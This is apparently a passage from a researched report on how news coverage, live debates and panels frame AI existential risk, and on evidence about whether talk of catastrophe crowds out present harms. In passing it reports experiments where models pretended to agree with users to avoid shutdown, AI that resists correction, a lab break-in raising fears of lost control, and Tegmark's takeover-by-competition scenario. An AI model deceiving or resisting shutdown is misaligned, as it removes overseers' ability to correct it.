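Research on climate coverage similarly found that reporters preferred stories with a central person, some drama and something new, and that these preferences influenced whom they quoted and how they balanced those sources. Coxon's resignation had all three. AI Impacts' survey of 1,580 researchers, published the same month, had no central person, and its answers were almost two years old.

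Some journalists are uneasy about the result. A reporter who covers AI every day wrote in Fortune (2026) that each new doomsday post leaves the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, accurately tells his readers that some smart people take the danger seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense, but this gives readers no way to choose between the two views.

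The habit of balance also affects who speaks for the doubters. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, broadcast on NPR on 15 September, the host Scott Detrow asked Brumfiel for the counterargument to "all of this doomerism". Brumfiel cited Jensen Huang, who thinks the break-ins are engineering problems that companies can fix. Brumfiel told listeners that Huang's company makes the chips, so they could take his interest into account. But Narayanan would have argued from the slow spread of technology, and Gebru from the people AI already harms. Neither shares Huang's commercial interest. Present harms came up only near the end, when Brumfiel mentioned deepfakes, scams and unhealthy relationships with chatbots as reasons to regulate AI that hold even for people who doubt the existential risk.

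## What happens when experts debate on a stage or panel

The organisers of a live debate word the question, choose the speakers, divide the time and decide what counts as winning, and each choice affects what the experts argue about. Experts on a stage can still speak for themselves, so a debate ought to be harder to oversimplify than a news report. When a reporter quotes Jensen Huang on behalf of everyone who doubts an AI catastrophe, Narayanan and Gebru have no chance to object.

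The charity Munk Debates held one of the best-known debates on AI risk at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023, according to its *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots.

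### What the motion left open

The motion, "AI research and development poses an existential threat," gave no date or probability. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity within 500 years could reasonably vote for it, and so could someone who expects AI to end humanity by 2030.

Both sides used the gaps. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, Tegmark, who spoke last, told the audience that people could vote for the motion without being certain, as long as they gave the danger a probability above zero. On that reading, almost everyone should vote yes. Mitchell pointed out that the motion was about research and development, and argued that if terrorists used AI to attack humanity, that would not make the research itself an existential threat.

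The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, didn't introduce Bostrom's definition of existential risk until after the opening statements and rebuttals. That definition covers more than extinction. The audience had already cast its first vote, so some people may have changed sides later just because they learned what the phrase meant.

A small change in wording can reverse a vote. Another motion, in Munk Debates' *Be it resolved*, was that the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time". Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% and the risks from nuclear war and engineered diseases at 5% each could vote for the 2023 motion and against this one.

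Some panel questions offer a choice between answers that could both be true. At a summit in April 2025, TIME asked a panel whether the pursuit of human-like AI was unlocking scientific breakthroughs or diverting attention from real risks. The AI scholar Kate Crawford said AGI had become "a marketing term" and proposed asking instead how to build systems that benefit everyone. Her question may be better, but answering it would not show whether Demis Hassabis was right to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years.

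### Allies who disagreed with each other

The four speakers in Toronto held at least three different positions. The table simplifies a longer comparison by von Wendt (2023) in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

| Speaker | Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Would it endanger humanity? | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Yes, unless people take the danger seriously | For |
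| Bengio | Yes, perhaps within 5 to 20 years | Yes, unless people take the danger seriously | For |
| LeCun | Yes, though important parts are missing | No, because engineers will make it docile | Against |
| Mitchell | No | No, because it would understand what people want | Against |

Tegmark compared the situation to sailing towards a waterfall. Mitchell doubted that the waterfall existed, and LeCun expected to find a way to deal with it when the boat got closer.

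This disagreement probably helped their side, because the motion fails if either of them is right. Suppose a listener gives Mitchell a 50% chance of being right that superhuman AI isn't coming and, if it does come, gives LeCun an 80% chance of being right that engineers can make it safe. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If the second speaker had only repeated Mitchell's argument, it would have stayed at 50%.

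Von Wendt, who supports the motion, suspects that LeCun also benefited from looking like the moderate between Mitchell and the other two. He suggests that Bengio might do better if he looked moderate beside somebody like Yudkowsky. He may be right about the effect on an audience, but choosing debaters this way makes a position more attractive without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

Because LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team, they also had no reason to argue with each other. *Munk Debate on AI*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, suggests that a better second opponent would have been someone who agreed with LeCun that AGI could easily be made safe and who could explain how. That would have tested his view more thoroughly, but it would have left out everyone who doubts that AGI is near.

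Organisers may also choose speakers for reasons unrelated to the argument. The third member of TIME's panel was Glenn Fogel, head of Booking Holdings, whose subsidiary Booking.com sponsored the summit, as TIME discloses. Fogel made a sensible point about the danger of moving fast and breaking things, but a labour economist or safety researcher in his place could have questioned Hassabis's forecast.

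### Nine minutes each

In Toronto, each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, or about ten minutes per speaker if shared equally, and then short closing statements. The recording lasts 1 hour and 33 minutes, according to Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023). By comparison, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project typically spent 80 hours on the same subject and hardly changed their estimates.

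In the rebuttals, each speaker had three minutes to answer twelve minutes of opposing argument, which favours points that listeners can grasp immediately. LeCun told The Hub (2023) before the debate that his main message would be that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. Most people in the hall had probably flown safely on a jet, so the comparison was easy to grasp. To answer him, Bengio had to explain why a method that relies on learning from failures might not work on a system that could resist correction. That explanation takes longer and depends on ideas that even most AI experts in Field's survey had never heard of.

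The time limit also put the sceptics at a disadvantage. In under a minute, Tegmark could list three ways AI might destroy humanity, each of which needs its own answer. A system might pursue a badly chosen goal, a murderous person might give it a murderous one, or machines might outcompete people at everything. Mitchell's claim that real intelligence includes knowing why people ask for things is a serious idea about how minds work, but in six minutes it can sound like mere confidence that a clever machine would be nice.

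When time is short, disputing the question also leaves speakers less time to argue their case. Open to Debate's *Transcript* records a live debate, with three-minute opening statements, on whether people should stop trusting AI agents with their information. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, began hers by asking whether people had ever started trusting agents or were "just kinda using them". Her objection to the wording was fair, but it used up part of her three minutes.

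### Three exchanges at cross purposes

LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe. They would start with systems about as smart as a mouse, check that these behaved properly, and only then build something smarter. Bengio replied that proposing a solution means admitting there is a problem.

LeCun and Bengio were talking about different dangers. LeCun meant the danger that will remain after years of safety work, while Bengio meant the danger that makes the work necessary. Similarly, in a city that chlorinates its water, a resident who says cholera is no threat and a waterworks engineer who says chlorination is needed to prevent it can both be right.

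They also disagreed about whether the precautions would work, a much more important question that deserved most of the evening. In his interview with The Hub, LeCun called the language models of the time "intrinsically unsafe" and said he had a design for something better, but nobody had built it, so "we don't know if it works". If engineers couldn't make superhuman AI safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars, which people considered in the 1950s and gave up as too dangerous. Bengio answered this last point in his rebuttal by comparing AI companies to the fossil fuel companies that hid the damage they were doing for the sake of profit. Two or three more rounds on those subjects might have shown the audience what LeCun's optimism depended on.

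The second misunderstanding was about time. Mitchell argued that AI posed no existential threat in the near future, and noted that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines. Her opponents replied that superhuman AI would take power away from people whenever it came, even if that took 300 years. Both claims could be true, because the motion had no date. Someone could expect an uncontrollable AI in 2300 and still see no existential threat in the near future.

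Even an attentive listener can confuse estimates of AI's timing with estimates of its danger. Von Wendt at first wrote that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop where most participants knew little about AI safety.

In the third exchange, Mitchell said that talk of an existential threat distracted people from disinformation and bias. Bengio answered that people should deal with both kinds of harm. The motion was about whether the threat exists, so Mitchell's point about what deserves attention didn't address it. A doctor can't rule out a suspected tumour because the scan would delay treatment of the patient's broken wrist. Mitchell had separate reasons for thinking the threat unreal, and her argument about distraction depends on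 them, since few people would call a 10% chance of extinction a distraction.

A moderator can sometimes separate such questions. Before the debate, Griffiths asked LeCun what he would have to see to become as concerned as Hinton. LeCun didn't say. He talked about why Hinton had changed his mind and about his own disagreement with him. On stage, Griffiths could have asked him, "If your design fails, would you vote for the motion?"

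The speakers did discuss probabilities. LeCun likened the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, according to von Wendt. Tegmark put the risk from AI above 10%, at least 10 million times higher. Mitchell wouldn't give a number.

Statistical errors are hard to correct in a live discussion because the moderator has to recognise them immediately. According to TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on *The Impact* in November 2026 that the median AI researcher saw about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". He left out permanent disempowerment, which the AI Impacts survey question also included, and a presenter would have to know the question's wording to notice the omission.

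### How the side with fewer votes won

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. At the end, the voting system broke down. Griffiths tried a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being, and promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket. In the final count, 64% supported the motion and 36% opposed it.

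Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains support during the evening, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as three percentage points, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a week after the event that the winners had gained four. Rounding can explain the difference. If support for the other side fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the published figures would be 67% and 64%, three points apart, but the actual drop of 3.8 points would round to four. Von Wendt had also seen an earlier result of 61 to 39, which rounding can't explain.

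The rule favours whichever side starts with fewer supporters. Suppose both teams in Toronto were equally persuasive, and each won over one in ten of the other side's initial supporters. Bengio and Tegmark would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, so their support would fall from 67% to 63.6%, which rounds to the reported 64%. To stay level, they would have needed to win over one in five of their opponents' supporters, twice the other team's rate.

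The result could also have shifted without anyone changing sides. The first vote took place in the hall and the last by email, and Munk Debates has not said how many people replied. If half of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents replied, that alone would lower support from 67% to 64%. People who had just watched their side do better than expected may well have been keener to vote.

Even if counted perfectly, a swing of three points could mean that 3% of the audience switched sides, or that 23% switched one way and 20% the other. The vote couldn't show whether LeCun or Mitchell had persuaded the converts, or whether they still held their new view a month later. Most of the voters had presumably paid for a ticket to hear about the subject, so they don't represent the general public.

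A vote is an especially poor measure of who argued better. Von Wendt thought LeCun and Mitchell came across as convincing despite having far weaker arguments. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *MUNK DEBATE ON AI (COMMENTARY)*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the panellists' case for an impending threat largely speculative and short of evidence. The organisers would have learned more by asking the audience for a probability and the main reason for it, though the results would have been harder to announce from a stage.

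### From danger to enforcement

The New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026 had a panel on AGI, with no motion or vote. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Michael Barbaro, host of the podcast *The Daily*, moderated it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

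He made exceptions for narrow models, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could also keep selling access to their existing models. They would use the pause to make those models more reliable, close security holes and help protect critical infrastructure.

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

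Hodak's objection changed the subject from danger to enforcement. Whether the objection is correct doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. But Hendrycks had invited it by proposing a ban, and anyone who proposes one should be able to say how to enforce it. An audience can easily mistake doubts about enforcement for doubts about the danger.

The two men also meant different things by AGI. Hodak said that today's models already qualify. To someone who thinks so, a warning about AGI sounds exaggerated because it is about a product that millions of people use.

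Hodak's objection is weaker for the next few years than for the long run. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which inspectors could find without monitoring private communications. But if better methods halved the number of chips needed for a given result each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 3,100 in five years and about 100 in ten. An indefinite pause would then eventually require governments to monitor many small computer rooms.

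Hendrycks's exceptions make the pause cheaper but harder to enforce. If companies may keep selling access to old models, their chips will run day and night, so an inspector has to work out whether a data centre is serving customers or secretly training a new model. If narrow models are exempt, the inspector also needs to know what kind of model a company is training.

None of the panellists was an obvious choice to settle how much surveillance a pause would need, which an expert on arms-control inspections could have told the audience. Hendrycks and Hodak were joined by Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Mati Staniszewski of the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, who arrived with 18 minutes left.

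Hendrycks also accused Anthropic of having no safety plan, and nobody from Anthropic was on the panel to answer. His proposal would require OpenAI to stop its training runs, but the heads of OpenAI appeared in a separate session at the same summit. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, when asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Sam Altman said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He also called for more caution. On a shared panel, Hendrycks might have asked him why that caution shouldn't include a pause.

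A 45-minute panel at Davos in January 2025 changed the subject in a similar way, according to Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025). RCR Wireless' *AGI at Davos* (2025) reports that the speakers had failed to agree on a definition of AGI before they went on stage. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, compared AI to aircraft, where "sometimes something bad happens, and we fix it." Bengio called some of Ng's claims "deadly wrong" and pointed to experiments in which models had pretended to agree with users to avoid being shut down. Then Jonathan Ross, who headed the chip company Groq, said the race between the United States and China could not be stopped. If he is right, Bengio's warning is more alarming and no less likely to be true.

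### Five experts and one word each

In October 2025 The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that three said no and gives each expert's detailed answer.

Readers learn much less from how many experts say yes or no than from their reasons. LeCun and Mitchell would both have counted as a no, although LeCun expects superhuman AI and Mitchell doesn't. If such an AI appeared next year, Mitchell's main reason would no longer hold, and LeCun's could be properly tested for the first time. Other people say no because they think AI could kill millions but not everyone, and a yes can mean a probability anywhere from 1% to near certainty.

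The experts might not disagree about the facts. Suppose all five put the chance of extinction at 2%, but three consider that too small to call a risk and two consider it far too large to ignore. The published result would again be three to two, and a reader would assume the experts expected different futures.

Five people are also too few to represent a profession. The Conversation doesn't claim that its five experts do, but "three out of five" sounds like a survey finding. Even if 70% of all AI experts would answer yes, at least three people in a random group of five would answer no about one time in six.

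In other respects this format is better than a stage. The experts didn't have to defend a side or compete for speaking time. Readers can also see who paid for whose research. Snoswell and colleagues disclose, for example, that Aaron Snoswell was on a team that received an OpenAI grant in 2024–2025. The count would be more useful if the editors sorted the answers by reason as well as by yes or no.

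### A panel on superintelligence and jobs

In January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis appeared together at Davos in a webcast session called "The Day After AGI". It covered when AGI would arrive and how it would affect society, the economy and international politics, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*.

The panel's title assumes that AGI is coming. Neither Mitchell nor Narayanan was there to object. Mitchell would have had to reject that assumption first, and Narayanan would have said that little need change the day after AGI arrives, because companies take years to adopt a new technology. The two speakers run rival AI companies but hold much the same position. Speakers like these can discuss the details expertly, but neither will ask whether the companies should be building AGI at all.

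Amodei stood by his forecast about entry-level office work. Hassabis expected new jobs to appear in the near term, but said that the world after AGI would be uncharted territory. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the different periods they had in mind, since Hassabis was optimistic only about the years before AGI. An economist on the panel could have asked Amodei how many workers he expected employers to displace each year and how long those workers would need to find other jobs.

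One argument does connect jobs to superintelligence, and Tegmark made it in 2023. In The Hub, he describes what he calls the most obvious way for people to lose control, which he says is "remarkably little discussed". He argues that companies that replace their workers with superhuman AI will beat those that don't. Companies with an AI chief executive will then beat those with a human one, and the same will happen with armies and governments. People will end up with no control over the future and no economic use. On this view, mass unemployment is an early stage of losing control, not a separate problem.

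When Tegmark's argument about companies replacing people with AI came up in Toronto, the opposing side answered that AI might not improve a company's performance, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their ability to make decisions. The first answer is relevant because the argument fails if companies gain nothing from replacing people. The second is weaker because a calculator doesn't decide which sums to do. A panel on superintelligence and jobs could usefully spend all its time on the steps of Tegmark's argument, starting with whether competition would force a board to hand its decisions to a machine.

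### Slower formats and their costs

The simplest improvement is to ask one question at a time. A workshop for reporters, described in *Journalism Workshop*, listed "How close are we to achieving AGI?" and "Will AI lead to mass unemployment?" as separate topics, along with the race against China and the role of government. A public debate could likewise use a motion such as "There is at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100", and then hold a separate vote on a pause. The first motion would have made it harder for Tegmark to win votes by arguing only that the probability is above zero, and for Mitchell to win them by arguing that talk of extinction is a distraction. But such a motion is duller, and it might lead people to believe that the risk can be measured precisely enough to tell 4% from 6%.

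Written exchanges let people check a claim before they answer it. Bengio could correct von Wendt's mistake about the 10 to 50% figure because it was in writing, whereas someone who misheard him in the hall left with the wrong number. When Russell and LeCun argued on Facebook in 2019, they also moved from a general quarrel to a precise one about safeguards. But far fewer people will read a long thread than watch a debate, and written exchanges favour those who write quickly and have the time.

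Speakers can also work together to find the crux of their disagreement. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a conversation between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers at Epoch AI. Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15. They traced the difference to whether acting independently over long periods is a much harder problem for AI than specialised tasks such as mathematics. Listeners can watch for progress on that problem, whereas a vote or a pair of dates would give them nothing to watch for. It probably helped that the two were colleagues with much shared background. LeCun and Yudkowsky would need much longer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that even a well-chosen crux may do little to reduce disagreement.

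A live debate can be followed by a slower discussion. After Whittaker and her opponent Neil Chilson left the stage, the host of Open to Debate brought them into a studio to go over the argument again. This takes only some extra time from the speakers, but listeners who stop after the main event will miss it.

Privacy makes it easier for people to admit doubts. The Curve, a yearly conference in Berkeley, brings together a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, campaigners, politicians and journalists. Much of it is held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what someone said but not who said it. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) writes that the leader of one AI laboratory said the Hugging Face break-in had substantially increased his concern that the laboratories would lose control. If he had said so at DealBook, reporters could have asked his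 company what it was going to do about it, but under the rule nobody outside the conference knows which company to ask.

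## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Melanie Mitchell and Bengio argued in Toronto about whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but neither had time to present evidence. The claim that it does is a prediction about how readers, editors, donors and legislators behave, so researchers can test it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

People who make the claim don't always say what they think is being lost. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which Nature told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini warned later that year that a focus on hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention. Nick Clegg made a similar point while he was head of global affairs at Meta, a company that researchers on present harms often criticise. The claim could mean any of these:

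- People who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms.
- Stories about catastrophe take up news space that stories about present harms would have filled.
- Catastrophe takes money and legislative time away from present harms.

Any of them could be true without the others. For example, a parliament might spend a year on superintelligence while its voters worry about fraud as much as before.

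### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

The best evidence is on public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts differed in content more than in tone.

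Participants in the first experiment then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up probability and seriousness, so in the second they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third used all three measures. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
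|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
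| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Concern about immediate harms rose in five of the six results, though only one of those rises was clearly more than chance. The sixth result, a fall of 0.42 points, is the only one that favours the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. A simple average of the two results gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

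The impact ratings are hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones, although human extinction would be worse than biased software. Perhaps those who had already given bias an eight had little room left on the scale to rate extinction higher.

So reading about one danger of AI doesn't reduce people's concern about another, at least not within a few minutes. A single exposure can't show the effect of a year of such headlines. The control group also read nothing, whereas someone who reads a newspaper story about extinction may miss one about wrongful arrests. And a rating scale lets people call every risk serious, but limited attention matters when they have to choose, as a reader with ten minutes to spare does. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their first two experiments, but in their article they test the distraction claim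 with ratings.

Hoes states the conclusion more carefully than the title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Polling from 2026 allows a rough check on the effect of longer exposure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure had hardly changed since March, despite the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation in between. If months of alarming news had made people forget about nearer harms, the figure would probably have fallen. But other news about AI may have kept it from falling, so this is weak evidence against crowding out.

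### News and searches

Existential risk appeared in only 7% of the articles on AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues studied, so it can't have displaced much coverage between 2022 and 2024. But it's unclear from this figure what editors would have printed instead. At a newspaper that runs two AI stories a week, a story about extinction replaces another AI story, though if it persuades the editor to hire an AI correspondent, stories about biased software may become more frequent too.

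No published study seems to have tested which of these happens, though doing so wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could count stories about bias, fraud and surveillance in the weeks before and after Coxon's post and see whether they became rarer.

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher, who admitted to being closer to the catastrophe camp, compared Google searches from before and after that spring's warnings. People searched for most of the best-known critics and organisations on the present-harms side at least as often afterwards. A simple statistical model linked a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk to a rise of 0.3 in searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most other effects were close to zero. The researcher conceded that the model left out other likely causes, and copyright covers far more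 than AI.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tracked worldwide searches until September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but were always rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. One present harm therefore raised public interest in regulation more than two years of warnings about extinction, and those warnings had evidently not exhausted that interest. However, the data stop a year before Coxon's post, and people also search out of curiosity, not only because they want governments to act.

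### Money and laws

The grants foundations announced in 2023 don't suggest that donors were abandoning work on present harms. That August, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, having given it $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but set no deadline. That is about as much as Coefficient Giving has put into its work on transformative AI since January 2024.

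Some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings of 2023, and funding can grow and still be lower than it would have been without those warnings. No one appears to have systematically compared the two fields' funding for 2024 to 2026.

Legislators have often dealt with both kinds of harm in the same year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, but signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several against deepfakes. A year later he signed a law on catastrophic risks and one on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other. When superintelligence was widely covered in the news in September 2026, the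 House of Representatives was preparing to vote on household electricity prices near data centres.

The clearest example of crowding out is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit if those bodies then handle them.

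*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a less direct version of the claim, in which talk of catastrophe makes AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment and so distracts from real harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about catastrophe. This fits the order of events better, since ChatGPT came out months before the open letters of 2023. Executives who argue for regulating themselves could still draw attention away from what their products do now.

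### Can an agenda shift while opinion stays the same?

Critics can accept Hoes and Gilardi's findings and still say that catastrophe dominates the agenda. Officials can decide which experts to invite and which risks get a working group without changing voters' minds, as at Bletchley. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence that talk of catastrophe doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

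Governments depend on research, so it matters who pays for it. Hanna and Bender complained in Scientific American in 2023 that too many publications on AI came from corporate laboratories or from academics with a lot of industry funding. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries also set the priorities, which leave out harms in places such as Kenya, where there have already been online misinformation campaigns. Some institutions have listened to the critics, however. The paper reports that the British House of Lords told policymakers not to let exaggerated fears for human existence distract them from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

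The reply is logically sound, but it needs examples of bills, grants or inquiries on present harms that were lost because of talk of catastrophe, and so far there are few. Narayanan used to accept the distraction argument but said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought that events in policy were also evidence against it, because the two camps had benefited from each other's efforts even though they were unwilling to work together.

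Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint. Yudkowsky has said that smaller, present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

### What moves people to act

The question matters to campaigners, who need to know which danger will get people to sign a petition. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by contacting a representative.

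Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average. According to the summary, they came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they were last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and two of his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and Blue State, a campaign agency. The fourth author works at a think tank. They worry about catastrophe themselves and want public anger about nearer harms to produce laws that would also reduce that danger, so the test supports a strategy they already favoured. It still contradicts the hope that warnings of extinction alone will start a mass movement.

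The method is also limited because it compares messages only with each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist, dragged down the whole mental health theme. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find extinction too remote from their own lives, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI directly.

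A real incident can change how people respond to warnings of catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on conservative and liberal focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script, which cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second script used the Hugging Face break-in instead, and catastrophe then seemed plausible to many participants, most of whom had never heard of the incident. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the break-in may not fully explain the difference.

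Both scripts began with present harms such as lost jobs and damage to children. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a say for citizens over data centres.

### What the public fears, and what experts fear

In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans which consequences of AI's growth carried a high risk. The figures in the table come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

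| Possible consequence | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 33% |

Even after a month of headlines about extinction, twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs as to human survival. The wording of the question matters a lot, as it does in surveys of researchers. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat *concerned* that future AI could threaten human survival, but it is much easier to say you are concerned than to say the risk is high. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

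People who fear extinction from AI don't seem preoccupied by it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the Hugging Face break-in. Of all voters, 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity to extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues, but only about 2% did both. Allowing for rounding in those percentages, roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. A fear that has so little effect on people's priorities is unlikely to be crowding out their other fears.

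Fewer surveys compare the public with experts directly. The Pew Research Center published one in April 2025, based on answers from 2024. In it, 64% of the public but only 39% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, while 55% of each group was highly concerned about biased decisions. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), 120 experts and 400 American voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it among the evidence that both groups consider catastrophic risks unlikely.

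Experts' priorities are as mixed as the public's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, and were chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so no single fear was dominant enough to crowd out the rest.

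### Laws that could serve both

Many Americans want protection from both kinds of harm. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

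Trippenbach and colleagues propose four kinds of rule that could serve both purposes: safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency with protection for whistleblowers. A government might introduce audits because a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself. It would then have inspectors with a right of access to AI companies, and those inspectors could later check whether a new model can break into computers.

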